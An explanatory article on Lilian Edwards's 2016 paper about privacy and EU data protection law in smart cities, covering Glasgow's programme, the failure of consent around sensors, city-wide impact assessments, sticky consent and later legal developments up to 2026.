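# Lilian Edwards on smart cities, the Internet of Things and data protection

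## The 2016 article, its origins in Glasgow and the law it examined

Lilian Edwards, a Scottish scholar of internet law, was Professor of E-Governance at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow when she published *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities* in January 2016. The article appeared in the European Data Protection Law Review (volume 2, issue 1, pages 28 to 58). It examines smart cities, which run services on data from networked sensors, merged with other public and private data. Edwards asked whether European data protection law could control the threats that such cities pose to their residents' privacy. She concluded that the law was inadequate and proposed research on ways to repair it.

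### Glasgow's £24 million and the conference at Strathclyde

The article began with Glasgow's win in a competition run by the Technology Strategy Board, the UK's innovation agency. The British government announced the result on 25 January 2013 in *£24 million investment will make Glasgow a city of the future*. More than 50 cities and urban areas had applied for money to study the idea, 30 received grants of £50,000 each, and Glasgow beat Bristol, London and Peterborough in the final round. The *Smart Cities Resource Page* of CREATe, a British research centre on copyright and business models, dates the award to 2012. That was probably the year of the competition, because the Board had invited bids in June, according to Silicon UK.

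The money paid for fairly ordinary things. The Knowledge Exchange's *future city glasgow successes challenges and legacy* (2016) describes riverside path lights that switch on when someone walks by, and street lighting that reports noise levels as they change. Traffic operators gained control of the city's signals so they could give late buses priority. The city also upgraded its CCTV cameras to full HD and gave their operators video analytics, software that helps staff spot and respond to events. Police Scotland uses the footage as evidence.

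Strathclyde was a partner in the programme. The government announced that the university would have a "City Observatory" in its new Technology and Innovation Centre, where researchers would analyse more than 200 feeds of information about Glasgow. Edwards held her conference, *Designing Smart Cities*, in the same centre on 31 March and 1 April 2015, and Glasgow City Council was among its supporters. Her own university and city therefore had a stake in the programme she was writing about, which gave her a close view of it and makes the article's critical tone more notable.

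The tone at the conference was critical too. According to Morwen Johnson, who attended, the surveillance scholar David Murakami Wood argued that every smart city is necessarily a surveillance city, whether or not its planners admit it. Daithí Mac Síthigh, a law lecturer who spoke on the final panel, listed seven criticisms that the geographer Rob Kitchin had discussed. One was that smart cities join two complex open systems, the city and its software, and so become "buggy, brittle, hackable". Mac Síthigh also heard that the International Organization for Standardization was already trying to standardise what a smart city is, with 46 core indicators and 56 supporting ones.

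"Smart city" is a loose term, needing 102 indicators, and Edwards found it challenging to keep the research within bounds. Edwards later wrote on CREATe's research blog that smart cities "can embrace almost every problem known to the information society", and that studying them had felt at one point like discussing "how we live now". The resulting article ran to about 15,000 words. A working paper appeared on 2 December 2015, and the journal version followed the next month.

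Kitchin submitted a report on smart city privacy and security to the Irish government a few days before Edwards's paper came out, so neither could draw on the other. On the website of his research project, The Programmable City, he described his report as focusing more on governance and policy, and Edwards's paper as more legal. He thought that together they gave a fairly comprehensive overview.

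### Three technologies in one bus journey

Edwards's central claim in the 2016 article is that smart cities combine what were then the three greatest threats to personal privacy (the Internet of Things, big data and the cloud), and that regulation had so far failed to deal effectively with any of them.

A passenger taps a card on a reader as she boards a bus. The bus reports its position every few seconds, and sensors in the road count the traffic ahead of it. The "Internet of Things" means everyday objects like these, with sensors and a network connection. Edwards also uses an older name, ubiquitous computing. The operator then pools millions of taps and positions, adds the weather, the events calendar and perhaps card payments, and searches the data for patterns that will improve the timetable. This is an example of big data, which means very large sets of records, often from several sources,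 that someone analyses for purposes nobody may have had in mind when the records were made. Few councils own enough computers for the job, so they rent storage and processing power in the cloud, which means a company's machines that they reach over the internet. In *Privacy, the Internet of Things and Smart Cities*, a lecture given at Nijmegen, Edwards (2016) pointed out that these machines are often outside the EU.

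The late bus does get its green light, but a record of the passenger's journey now exists, and other people will find uses for it. Edwards's example in the lecture was Oyster, the travel card of London's transport authority. In 2006 the Guardian reported that police had asked for Oyster customers' personal information 243 times and obtained it 229 times. Two years later the Evening Standard counted more than 3,000 requests in under a year. In February 2012 the transport authority released figures showing that the Metropolitan Police had made 22,000 requests since then. These figures show how quickly a system for collecting fares can become a source of evidence about where people have been. They don't prove misuse, since the police may have had good reason for every request.

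In the abstract of the 2015 version of *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities*, Edwards says that writers on privacy had examined each of the three at length, especially big data and the cloud, but that the combination was "under-explored". Most academic work on smart cities in Europe came from technologists, sociologists, and urban and environmental researchers. She thought this work focused on the benefits, often uncritically, with Kitchin among the few exceptions.

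The abstract does not explain what combining the three technologies adds, but the bus example suggests an answer. Each technology makes a different legal safeguard harder to apply. Sensors collect data from people who may not notice them, which makes it hard to ask permission first. Big data depends on reusing data, which European law restricts. Cloud storage places the records with another company, possibly in another country, where a passenger will struggle to trace them. If only one safeguard were harder to apply, the other two might compensate, but in a smart city all three problems affect the same record at once. This overlap matters much more to the argument than whether "three greatest" is the right ranking.

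Edwards adds that Europeans cannot simply borrow American answers, because the United States has no "omnibus" data protection law covering personal data of every kind. *Smart Cities* (2023) describes American privacy law as "relatively more sector-specific and harm-based". An American lawyer faced with the bus passenger's record would ask which statute, if any, governs that type of record, and what harm its use has caused. In Europe, the general law applies because the record is about an identifiable person, even if nobody has been harmed. A remedy designed to fill gaps between American statutes may therefore be unnecessary in Europe, and may conflict with rules already in force there.

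### Who owns the city's data

Edwards also worried about how cities pay for smart services, often through public-private partnerships in which a company supplies the capital or equipment and runs the service under contract. In her lecture, she describes the result as the outsourcing of "public" services, such as surveillance, health and perhaps waste collection, to private companies "along with the [big]data". In its summary of Edwards (2016), *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities*, the Sharing Cities Alliance counts both this private "ownership" and the technologies themselves among the great threats to citizens' privacy.

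Suppose a company installs the card readers and software for the buses, and after ten years holds the records of every journey made in that time. The council cannot easily change supplier, because a rival would start without that history. The company can use what it has learned to build products for other customers. A passenger who objects must take it up with a firm over which she has no vote. This fear appeared in the programme of the 2015 conference as the question of how to stop smart cities from turning into the modern version of "company towns", the settlements in which one employer owned the houses and shops as well as the factory.

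Glasgow shows how companies become involved in a city's systems, but not that they take control of its data. Cities Today reports that the city installed its intelligent streetlights in partnership with the firm LED Roadways, and quotes a director of Microsoft UK praising the data hub that received their readings. But the readings, of footfall and traffic flow, were to be free for anyone to view, which is close to the opposite of private capture, at least for simple counts. Edwards seems to have regarded the matter as unsettled, since she asked for more independent research on ambient environments (places with sensing built into the surroundings), and on partnerships in particular.

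"Ownership" is also an imprecise word here, because European data protection law determines who is accountable for using information about a person, not who owns it.

### The European law that Edwards had to work with

When Edwards wrote, the main law was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995), the Data Protection Directive. It applied to *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The test of "identifiable" was broad, covering every means that the holder of the data "or any other person" was reasonably likely to use to identify someone. A travel card number without a name was therefore personal data if somebody could plausibly match it to a bank payment. The position of a bus was also information about its driver if a rota showed who was at the wheel. Truly anonymous data fell outside the law, which gave operators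 a reason to call their data anonymous. In the Nijmegen lecture, Edwards mentioned the phone company O2, which collected location data from its users on the London Underground, as a case where such claims arise, and noted that re-identifying people was becoming easier.

The duties fall on the *controller*, which the Directive defines as the body that "alone or jointly with others determines the purposes and means of the processing". An EU court judgment in CYRILLA's online collection sets out this definition. In a partnership, the council and its contractor are therefore both controllers if they decide together what to do with the journey records. A contract that hands the data to the company does not by itself release the council from its duties if the council still has a say in how the data are used.

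A controller needs a *lawful ground* for whatever it does with personal data. There are six, and one is enough:

- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person, as when an operator records a journey in order to charge for it;
- a legal obligation, such as keeping accounts;
- an interest essential to the person's life;
- a task in the public interest or under official authority, which would cover a good deal of what a council does to manage traffic;
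- *legitimate interests*, where the controller has a good reason of its own, for example detecting fare fraud, and the person's interests or rights do not override it.

Consent is thus only one legal basis for processing personal data, and a city may lawfully collect a great deal without asking anyone. This limits how much follows from Edwards's best-known point, that people surrounded by sensors get no real chance to agree or refuse. Where a controller does rely on consent, the Directive sets a high standard, requiring a "freely given specific and informed indication" of the person's wishes. Passengers who have no other way to get to work do not freely consent by boarding the bus, and their consent is not informed if they have never heard of the sensors.

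*Purpose limitation* applies whichever legal ground the controller chooses. The controller must specify explicit and legitimate purposes when it collects data, and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. The rule is looser for historical, statistical and scientific uses, provided that nobody uses the results to make decisions about particular individuals. A transport operator may therefore study records of past journeys to redraw its routes. If it sold those records to an insurer, which then used them to set one passenger's premium, it would struggle to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one.

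The Directive has a large exemption, however, which smart cities can easily fall under. It does not cover processing for public security or for the state's work in criminal law, and its preamble gives video surveillance for those purposes as an example. If a council's traffic camera records identifiable people, the Directive applies, but it does not apply when the police use the same pictures to investigate a crime. National law could still regulate that use, but the European rules on purpose and consent do not. In a city like Glasgow, which brought traffic management and public-space CCTV together in a single operations centre, both kinds of processing can take place in the same room.

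The second statute is the *ePrivacy Directive* of 2002, amended in 2009, which has special rules for electronic communications and requires consent in two situations. A phone company must get a customer's consent before using their location for marketing or extra services, and must let them withdraw it later. Anyone who stores information on a user's device, as websites do with cookies, must generally get consent too. Edwards stressed in her lecture that where these rules apply, no other legal ground is enough. Two companies with almost identical data about a person can therefore have quite different duties, depending on which technology produced it. A bus company that learns where passengers are from its own card readers may be able to rely on legitimate interests, but a phone company that supplies the same information from its network may not.

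The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was about to replace the Directive. It was still a draft when Lachlan Urquhart and Ewa Luger wrote about it in SCL's *Smart Cities*, as part of a series of articles that came out of the 2015 conference, and nearly final when Edwards's article appeared. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from May 2018. A regulation binds everyone directly, whereas a directive takes effect through each member state's own laws, which had left real differences between countries. The basic concepts hardly changed. In her lecture, Edwards compares the old and new provisions and notes that the core definition of personal data is unchanged and that the list of grounds has moved from article 7 of the Directive to article 6 of the GDPR. One new provision that mattered for smart cities was a duty to assess the risks of some projects in advance, which Edwards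 wanted to apply to the city as a whole.

The definitions are now under negotiation again. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a position on amending the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the changes as a simplification. The member states would keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They would also state in the GDPR that developers may rely on legitimate interests, without consent, when they use personal data to build and run AI systems. None of this is law yet, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

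## Edwards's argument that consent and notice fail where sensors are everywhere

The first problem Edwards named in *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities* was that people in a smart city have little opportunity to give meaningful consent to the use of their data. She was criticising *notice and choice*, the model in which an organisation tells people how it will use their data and they then agree or refuse. She had already doubted this model in a 2013 chapter on social networking sites, which treated online consent as largely illusory. Getting consent is harder still when the sensor is on a lamp post, because there is no web page on which to ask for it.

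### The argument step by step

1. Consent is valid in European law only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, with the relevant information, and indicates it in some way.
2. Designers build ambient systems to go unnoticed, and many have no screen, so there is no moment for giving notice or for agreeing.
3. In a street or on public transport, the only way to refuse is to give up the service, so agreement is not free.
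4. Operators often do not know, when they collect data, what they will later do with them, so agreement is neither specific nor informed.
5. Consent in such places is therefore rarely valid.

The second step rests on what engineers are trying to achieve. In her Nijmegen lecture, Edwards quoted the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wanted technologies to weave themselves "into the fabric of everyday life" until nobody could tell them apart from it. A heating system would be worse if it asked permission before every reading. In *Smart Cities*, Urquhart and Luger similarly argue that physically embedded technology is harder to explain to people than a website. A council can still give notice with a sign, as it does for CCTV, but the sign offers no way to decline.

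The third step is stronger in some places than in others. Edwards distinguishes public places such as smart roads, where people can refuse only by rejecting the whole service, from homes and from shopping centres, which are partly private. A commuter with one bus route has less choice than a shopper with three supermarkets nearby. Article 7(4) of the GDPR supports Edwards here, because it requires anyone judging whether consent is free to consider whether a company has made its service conditional on data that the service does not need.

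The fourth step is the weakest as an argument about consent in particular. A controller with no purpose in mind breaches purpose limitation whichever lawful ground it chooses, and many city systems do have a clear purpose, such as a sensor that counts cars to time a traffic light. The conclusion does not depend on this step, though, because consent still fails if there is no moment for agreement or no way to refuse.

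### A dilemma between two sets of rules

A controller that cannot get consent may still process sensor data without asking the person. Edwards thought that general data protection law would probably accept another ground, such as legitimate interests, for much of what sensors collect. A controller might also claim that its data are anonymous.

The ePrivacy Directive creates the opposite difficulty, because its two consent rules accept no other legal ground. Article 9 covers phone location data, and article 5(3) covers storing information on a user's device ("terminal equipment") or reading information already there. The exceptions are narrow. A provider may use location data that it has made anonymous, and a device may store what is strictly necessary for a service its user has requested. Otherwise, an operator cannot lawfully go ahead without consent, even where it has no sensible way to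 ask for it.

One law may therefore let a smart city's operator act without a person's agreement, while the other requires agreement that she has no practical way to give. Which law applies can depend on definitions that legislators wrote with phones and cookies in mind. Edwards asked, for example, whether a shared driverless taxi or a smart escalator is the terminal equipment of a "user".

### A shopping centre that counts phones

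One of Edwards's examples is a shopping centre that measures footfall from visitors' mobile phones and may match the results with CCTV or card payments. The centre could measure footfall with Wi-Fi receivers at its entrances, because a phone looking for a network sends out short signals containing a number that identifies the device. It could use these numbers to work out how many phones came in, how long they stayed and how many had been there before. Many newer phones change the number from time to time, which makes the counts less reliable.

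A phone goes nearly everywhere with the same person, so the centre would struggle to claim that it records phones and not people. Edwards acknowledged that this was once a fair point about RFID tags, the small radio chips that shops attach to goods, because a tag gave only the location of a thing. A phone's number, like the number on a travel card, is personal data if somebody could plausibly match it to a person. If the centre matches a phone beside a till with a card payment at the same moment, it is close to finding a name. Even if it never does this, it owns the cameras and its tenants have the payment records, so it would be hard to argue that identification is not reasonably likely.

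The centre's next defence would be anonymisation, which the advertising company JCDecaux tried in France. Christofi, Wauters and Valcke (2021) cite the case in *Smart Cities, Data Protection and the Public Interest Conundrum*. JCDecaux wanted to estimate pedestrian flows at La Défense, a business district outside Paris, by detecting passing phones, and it planned to scramble each phone's number. The French data protection authority, CNIL, refused permission in July 2015, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the refusal in 2017. JCDecaux wanted to know how often the same people came back, so each phone had to keep a recognisable code, which would have let the company single out the phone's owner even without a name. Hourly totals would not single anyone out, provided the centre deleted the numbers behind them, but it would still need a lawful ground for holding those numbers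 until then.

Coded data may be personal for the organisation that collects them but not for a contractor that receives them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed them to the consultants Deloitte with a code in place of each name. Only the Board could connect the codes to the names. The Court held that coded data are personal for a recipient only if the recipient has means reasonably likely to identify the people. But the Board could identify them, so it had to tell them at the time of collection who would receive their comments. If the shopping centre sends coded records to an analytics firm, those records may not be personal data for the firm. The centre must still tell visitors about the firm, which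 is hard to do at a busy entrance.

If the data are personal, the centre needs a lawful ground for processing them. It has no contract with someone who just walks in, and it has no public task, which leaves consent and legitimate interests. An app could ask for consent, but only from visitors who install it, and Edwards doubted the quality of consent that apps obtain. Counting customers is an acceptable purpose for legitimate interests, but the centre must also show that it needs these data to do so. A beam across the doorway can count visitors without recording their phones, so a centre that wants only totals will probably fail on necessity. A centre that wants to study return visits has more need of phone data, but it must also justify following individuals.

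National regulators disagree about when companies may count phones without consent. Christofi and colleagues report that since 2020 France's CNIL has accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis only if the company makes the data anonymous within minutes, or replaces the numbers with codes immediately and makes them anonymous within 24 hours. In privately owned spaces, the Dutch authority accepts this basis only for the safety of passers-by, not for commercial goals. The same receivers might therefore be lawful in France but not in the Netherlands.

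Matching phones with CCTV is more serious if the cameras recognise faces, because the GDPR treats biometric data that identify a person as sensitive. Explicit consent is then the only legal ground left for using the data for marketing or similar commercial purposes. Nobody gives explicit consent by walking past a camera. Edwards's argument applies fully here, because the law requires consent where people can hardly give it.

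Article 9 of the ePrivacy Directive probably does not cover the centre's own receivers, because it binds providers of communications services and those they authorise. Edwards was more willing to apply it, because a recital added in 2009 extends the rules to systems that use such services as basic infrastructure, and she thought most of the Internet of Things fitted that description. If the centre bought its figures from a phone company, article 9 would clearly apply, and the company would have to anonymise the records or get its customers' consent.

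Article 5(3) is harder to apply. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, interpreted it in Guidelines 2/2023, finalised in October 2024. The Board says a connected device can be terminal equipment even if it keeps data only briefly or reaches the network through a phone, which largely settles a doubt Edwards had raised about fitness trackers. It also says a company gains access to information when it instructs a device to send that information back. A shopping centre's app that reads an identifier from the phone would therefore need consent, unless this was strictly necessary for a service the visitor had requested. A receiver that only picks up signals sends no instruction, so the rule may not cover it. To fill this gap, the Commission proposed in 2017 to let shops collect such signals if they displayed a prominent notice, but it withdrew the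 proposal in 2025.

Smart meters, which send a household's energy readings to the supplier, are almost the reverse case. Notice is easy because the supplier knows its customer and can write to her, but she has no choice if national law requires the meter. (EU legislation in 2009 set a target of equipping 80% of electricity consumers with smart meters by 2020, in countries that judged the change worthwhile.) The supplier can rely on its contract or a legal obligation instead of her consent. Better signs might help the shopper, but they would not let the householder refuse.

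### Whether other lawful grounds protect people better

The failure of consent may not matter much if consent was never the main legal ground for processing data in a city. Christofi and colleagues accept that people in a smart city have little free choice, and see this as an "excellent opportunity" to turn to grounds that place responsibility on the controller. Consent leaves people to judge risks they cannot see, whereas an organisation that relies on a public task or legitimate interests must justify its processing, and a regulator can check its reasons. People can also object to the processing, and the organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

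This is probably the strongest objection to centring the debate on consent, but it applies less to Edwards, who listed the other grounds herself. In *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities* she also proposed moving at least partly away from notice and choice. The disagreement is over whether the alternatives protect people as well as their defenders hope.

Councils mostly cannot use one of those alternatives, legitimate interests. The GDPR bars public authorities from relying on it when they perform their tasks, because the legislature, not the authority, should decide when those tasks justify using personal data. Christofi and colleagues think a council might still use this ground for a research pilot outside its ordinary functions. Once the pilot became a public service, the council would need to rely on its public task instead.

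That ground has two safeguards: the processing must be necessary, and the task must have a basis in EU or national law. Either can be weak. In *Huber*, a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents, the Court of Justice accepted that processing could be necessary if it made the application of the law more effective. Almost any sensor could pass that test, since more data can usually make something more efficient. Regulators have since become stricter and expect a controller to choose the least intrusive method that works. The legal basis can be just as broad. Belgian municipalities may act on anything in the "communal interest", which no statute defines, so residents can learn very little from the law about which sensors to expect. Christofi and her colleagues argue that risky projects need more specific legislation.

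Private companies make the balancing decision themselves, at least at first. Christofi and colleagues argue that even a well-meaning company is likely to find in its own favour. It can put a figure on its expected revenue, while the harm to passers-by is vague and hard to measure. Courts also tend to assume that people expect less privacy in public. The French and Dutch rules on phone counting limit companies' discretion, but no such rules cover most sensors.

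A more basic problem with the right to object is that people who haven't been asked to agree in advance must still know that the sensor exists and who runs it. The other legal grounds can replace consent without solving this problem of notice. Edwards's argument about notice therefore holds despite the objection, but whether it matters in practice depends on how much people know about the sensors around them.

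### What people know and want

When Edwards was writing, the available figures were mostly about the web. The European Commission surveyed about 28,000 people across the EU in March 2015 for its Special Eurobarometer 431. 15% felt they had complete control over the information they provided online, and 31% felt they had none. About seven in ten thought organisations should need explicit approval in every case before collecting personal data.

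*Sensing the City*, by Cottrill, Jacobs and colleagues, reports a British survey from November 2018 about sensors in public places. A survey company collected 227 responses online, with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Respondents rated their concern about hypothetical scenarios from 0 to 4. Flood sensors scored 1.66 and traffic emission sensors 2.07. A smart meter that let the council see a household's energy use scored 2.31, and one that let a private company track it scored 2.48. Having to swipe a personal ID card to use a rubbish bin scored 2.86, and a toy that sent children's conversations to its manufacturer scored 3.30. People seemed to worry least when they could see why someone needed the data, which fits the case for judging a system by its purpose.

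The same survey asked what information people would want about a bus stop that switches on its lights when it detects voices or phones. Most preferred to find the details online, although many also wanted some at the stop. A privacy policy was not particularly popular. These answers suggest that notice could work better than it usually does, at least for people who know there is something to look up.

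Many people may not know they are in a smart city. For *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2026), Alsarih, Omoronyia and Ramokapane interviewed 19 people, eight in Bristol and eleven in a new financial district in Riyadh. All lived or worked in a place known as a smart city, and the researchers had selected people who used its technology, yet three were unsure whether they were in a smart city. Most considered consent important but could not see how it would work. "Just by living here, I guess you consent," one Bristol participant said. Participants in Riyadh were more willing to let the government collect data without asking, while those in Bristol more often wanted an explanation or a choice. Eight people cannot represent Bristol or Britain, but their answers closely match Edwards's second and third steps.

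Making sensors more visible only partly helps people understand them. In November 2024 Todt, Kablo and colleagues, in *The city isn't uploading me to TikTok*, had 172 people walk through a mock station gate with six sensors, including cameras, radar and Wi-Fi. The researchers pointed out and named every sensor, and half the participants also saw live pictures of the data most of the sensors were collecting. Before the walk, 78.5% had some concern about video cameras but only 37.8% about radar, even though other researchers have identified people by radar, in groups of up to 95. Seeing the sensors and their data improved participants' understanding, but their beliefs still did not fully match what the sensors can do. The participants were 23 on average, and more than three quarters had a background in IT, so the general public may well understand less.

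A person's body disturbs Wi-Fi signals in a distinctive way, and Todt and colleagues cite systems that use this to identify people who carry no device. Many participants were unconcerned about Wi-Fi because they mistakenly thought they could avoid any risk by not joining a public network. People cannot refuse this kind of identification by leaving their phones at home. The ePrivacy rules on phones would not seem to help either, since there is no phone to protect.

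### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would have changed both sides of Edwards's dilemma. Information would have counted as personal for a company only if that company could realistically identify someone. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* links this idea to *EDPS v SRB*, and adds that the Commission could also have set criteria for when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations. The shopping centre's analytics firm would have had a stronger argument that data protection law did not apply to it.

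The member states have rejected much of this. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), their compromise text of May 2026 removed the new test of personal data and a plan to move the rules on cookie consent. White reports that their October position also adds standards for replacing names with codes.

The Digital Omnibus proposals would relax consent requirements in a few cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that websites would not need consent to measure advertising that depends on the content of a page, or to limit how often someone sees an advertisement. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again. These changes might make browsing less tiresome, but they offer little to someone walking past a sensor, who is never asked for consent.

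In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) described the camps in the European Parliament as far apart. Both halves of Edwards's dilemma still applied in December 2026.

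## Edwards's proposed remedies: assessing the whole city and giving consent in advance

Edwards offered a research agenda more than a finished set of remedies. The Sharing Cities Alliance, in its summary of *Privacy, Security and Data Protection in Smart Cities*, lists four directions in which she wanted research and legislation:

- an impact assessment for smart cities;
- "pre-consent" or "sticky consent", meaning privacy preferences that people set once and software then applies for them;
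- laws on algorithmic transparency, and ways to make the resulting information understandable to consumers;
- a move, at least in part, away from notice and choice.

In the abstract of the 2015 working paper, Edwards named only two remedies: a compulsory assessment, and software that shows people when a system needs their consent and what consenting would mean. The software is a more modest remedy than sticky consent because people still make each decision themselves.

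### One assessment for the whole city

A privacy impact assessment is a study of a project's risks that an organisation writes before the project starts. Edwards wanted a "holistic" assessment, and in her Nijmegen lecture she raised the idea of assessing smart cities as an "organic whole".

Assessing each system separately can miss what the combined data reveal. Suppose a card reader records that one passenger left the bus at 6.02 pm, and a camera across the road counts one person entering a clinic at 6.04. The card reader's records don't mention the clinic, and the camera's don't include names. Only someone who assessed both would see that together they show which cardholder went to the clinic.

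Christofi (2023) argues in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* that harm can also build up when nobody merges the records. Human rights law allows restrictions on privacy for a good public purpose if they are proportionate. Christofi imagines a city that puts smart cameras in its squares, then sensors in its parks to study how people exercise, then street lights that dim when people are noisy at night. Each project might be proportionate, but together they could leave residents few places to go unobserved, and some people might start to avoid the monitored places. Research in Amsterdam found that residents felt uncomfortably visible, but Christofi acknowledges that nobody knows whether this changes their behaviour.

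Courts are unlikely to deal with this, because they judge the project in front of them. When a claimant challenged a British police trial of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal declined to consider how the police might use the technology in future.

Christofi therefore turns to environmental law, which has long dealt with the problem. EU rules require a developer's environmental study to cover the project's effects combined with those of other existing or approved projects. Public authorities must also assess some of their plans and programmes before anyone proposes individual projects under them. An assessor might start with a river, establish its present condition, list everything that affects it and estimate how much more it can take. A city could assess its residents' ability to cross town unrecorded in the same way, though it couldn't measure this as precisely as the concentration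 of a chemical.

### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

Edwards's precedents were voluntary. Between 2009 and 2012, industry and regulators negotiated an EU framework for assessing the privacy risks of RFID tags, and a similar one for smart meters followed. In her lecture, Edwards reported "anecdotal low industry take up". This is weak evidence, but low take-up would be unsurprising, because a company that volunteers must pay for the assessment and creates a record of risks that critics can use against it.

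Each framework also covered only one technology, so even if every company had taken part, nobody would have studied meters, tags and cameras together. Edwards's proposed assessment addressed both weaknesses because it would be compulsory and cover the whole city.

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the GDPR has required controllers to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article lists large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area as an example, so many smart city projects need an assessment. The controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

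But Article 35 does not require a city-wide study. One assessment may cover several similar operations, and the GDPR's preamble suggests a broader study when public authorities plan a shared platform, but this is optional. Christofi found no duty in the GDPR or in regulators' guidelines to consider how a project interacts with others. Controllers need not publish their assessments, so a council that wanted to add up the risks might not be able to see the bus company's. Some regulators' methods focus on compliance with the GDPR, especially data quality and security, and would probably miss an effect such as people avoiding a square.

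Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk AI system. A council that used such a system to help decide who receives a benefit would have to consider discrimination as well as privacy. But the duty applies to one system at a time, so it doesn't require a city-wide study either. Article 27 also excludes AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which are among the main services of a smart city.

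No city has to carry out this second kind of assessment yet. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them. However, AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

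The amendment also lets organisations refer to a DPIA they have already done instead of repeating it. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* supports the change because organisations must still assess the effects on fundamental rights. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the change could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection.

### Who would carry out the assessment

Edwards's proposal would be hard to apply in Amsterdam. Christofi cites research by Voorwinden, who identified 321 smart city initiatives there and found no central strategy behind them. An organisation made up of the municipality and its partners coordinates them only loosely. Under Article 35, each controller is responsible for its own processing, so all of these initiatives could comply without anyone having examined their combined effect. A law requiring a city-wide study would first have to name the body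 responsible and give it the right to see other organisations' plans.

Toronto had an easier task. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed to develop a lakeside district there with sensors and digital services throughout. Edgeryders' *Smart City Data Narratives* reports that the public body coordinating the project decided to have the proposal's impact evaluated on the basis of human rights and digital rights. This was possible because there was one developer with one plan, whereas most cities grow one project at a time, more like Amsterdam. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in May 2020, so nobody could compare the predictions with a finished district.

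In *Getting smarter about smart cities*, a report for the Irish government, Rob Kitchin (2016) gave more attention to who would do the work. He blamed a "haphazard and uncoordinated" approach to privacy and security on the ad hoc way cities had developed their systems. He proposed bodies at three levels. An advisory board would help set the city's strategy, and a committee would oversee governance, ethics and security. A core team would handle daily work, including privacy and security assessments, with a separate team for computer emergencies.

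Kitchin also recommended legal and technical measures, but he presented them all as inexpensive and not "heavy handed". Cities could adopt his committees without waiting for a new law, but reluctant ones could ignore them. Edwards's compulsory assessment would bind reluctant cities too, but it would need a new law. The two proposals would work best together, with Kitchin's oversight committee carrying out the assessment that Edwards wanted the law to require.

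In 2023, the regulators of the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection in technology, took an approach closer to Kitchin's. The German data protection authority, BfDI, in *Berlin Group has adopted Working Paper on "Smart Cities"* (2023), describes their paper as practical support for cities, service providers and regulators. The group called on everyone involved to apply existing data protection principles in line with its recommendations. These are useful to a council that wants to comply, but they are not binding.

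Cities have asked for something closer to Edwards's two remedies. In *For a consent-based and transparent data management in cities*, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights calls for human rights assessments and wider use of consent-based data sharing.

### Privacy icons

Edwards also suggested privacy icons, giving the EU's RFID icon as an example. A symbol on a shop door is a much faster way than a privacy policy to tell customers that there are tag readers inside. However, *Privacy-Aware Internet of Things Notices in Shared Spaces* (2020), a survey of research on such notices, found that signs convey almost nothing about what happens to the data.

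A display can give more detail. *PrivacyCube* (2022) describes a prototype for the home that shows which connected devices are active nearby and lights up to show each way they use data. This might suit a visitor to a home, but a commuter is unlikely to stop and study such displays along a street. The GDPR lets controllers use standardised icons and requires those in electronic form to be machine-readable, so a person's phone could detect an icon that she had missed.

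### How sticky consent would work

With sticky consent, the phone would do more than notice the icon:

1. A person sets her preferences once. She might allow sensors to count her but refuse face recognition.
2. Her phone detects a sensor nearby, either from a beacon's radio signal or by looking up her location in an online registry.
3. Software on the phone compares the operator's policy, written in a form that computers can read, with her preferences.
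4. The software accepts, refuses or asks her.
5. It keeps a record of the decision.

The conditions can also travel with the data. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines on data protection in research, describes "sticky policies" that attach a statement of permitted purposes and trusted users to the data. In Edwards's phrase, the person's choice sticks rather than a label on her data, but one system could use both.

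Researchers have built much of this. Cunche, Le Métayer and Morel built a prototype for *A Generic Information and Consent Framework for the IoT* (2018) that uses both beacons and registries. It works even if the person has had no previous contact with the operator, such as a shopper entering a shopping centre that counts phones. A team at Carnegie Mellon University developed registries of connected devices and a phone assistant that warns people when something nearby is collecting personal data.

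The best test results come from phone apps, where people's choices are easier to observe. *A Value-Centered Exploration of Data Privacy and Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2022) describes a Carnegie Mellon assistant from 2016 that recommended privacy settings to Android users. In a field study, participants accepted 78.7% of its recommendations and later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had accepted. They may have kept the rest because they were satisfied or because they didn't care enough to change them.

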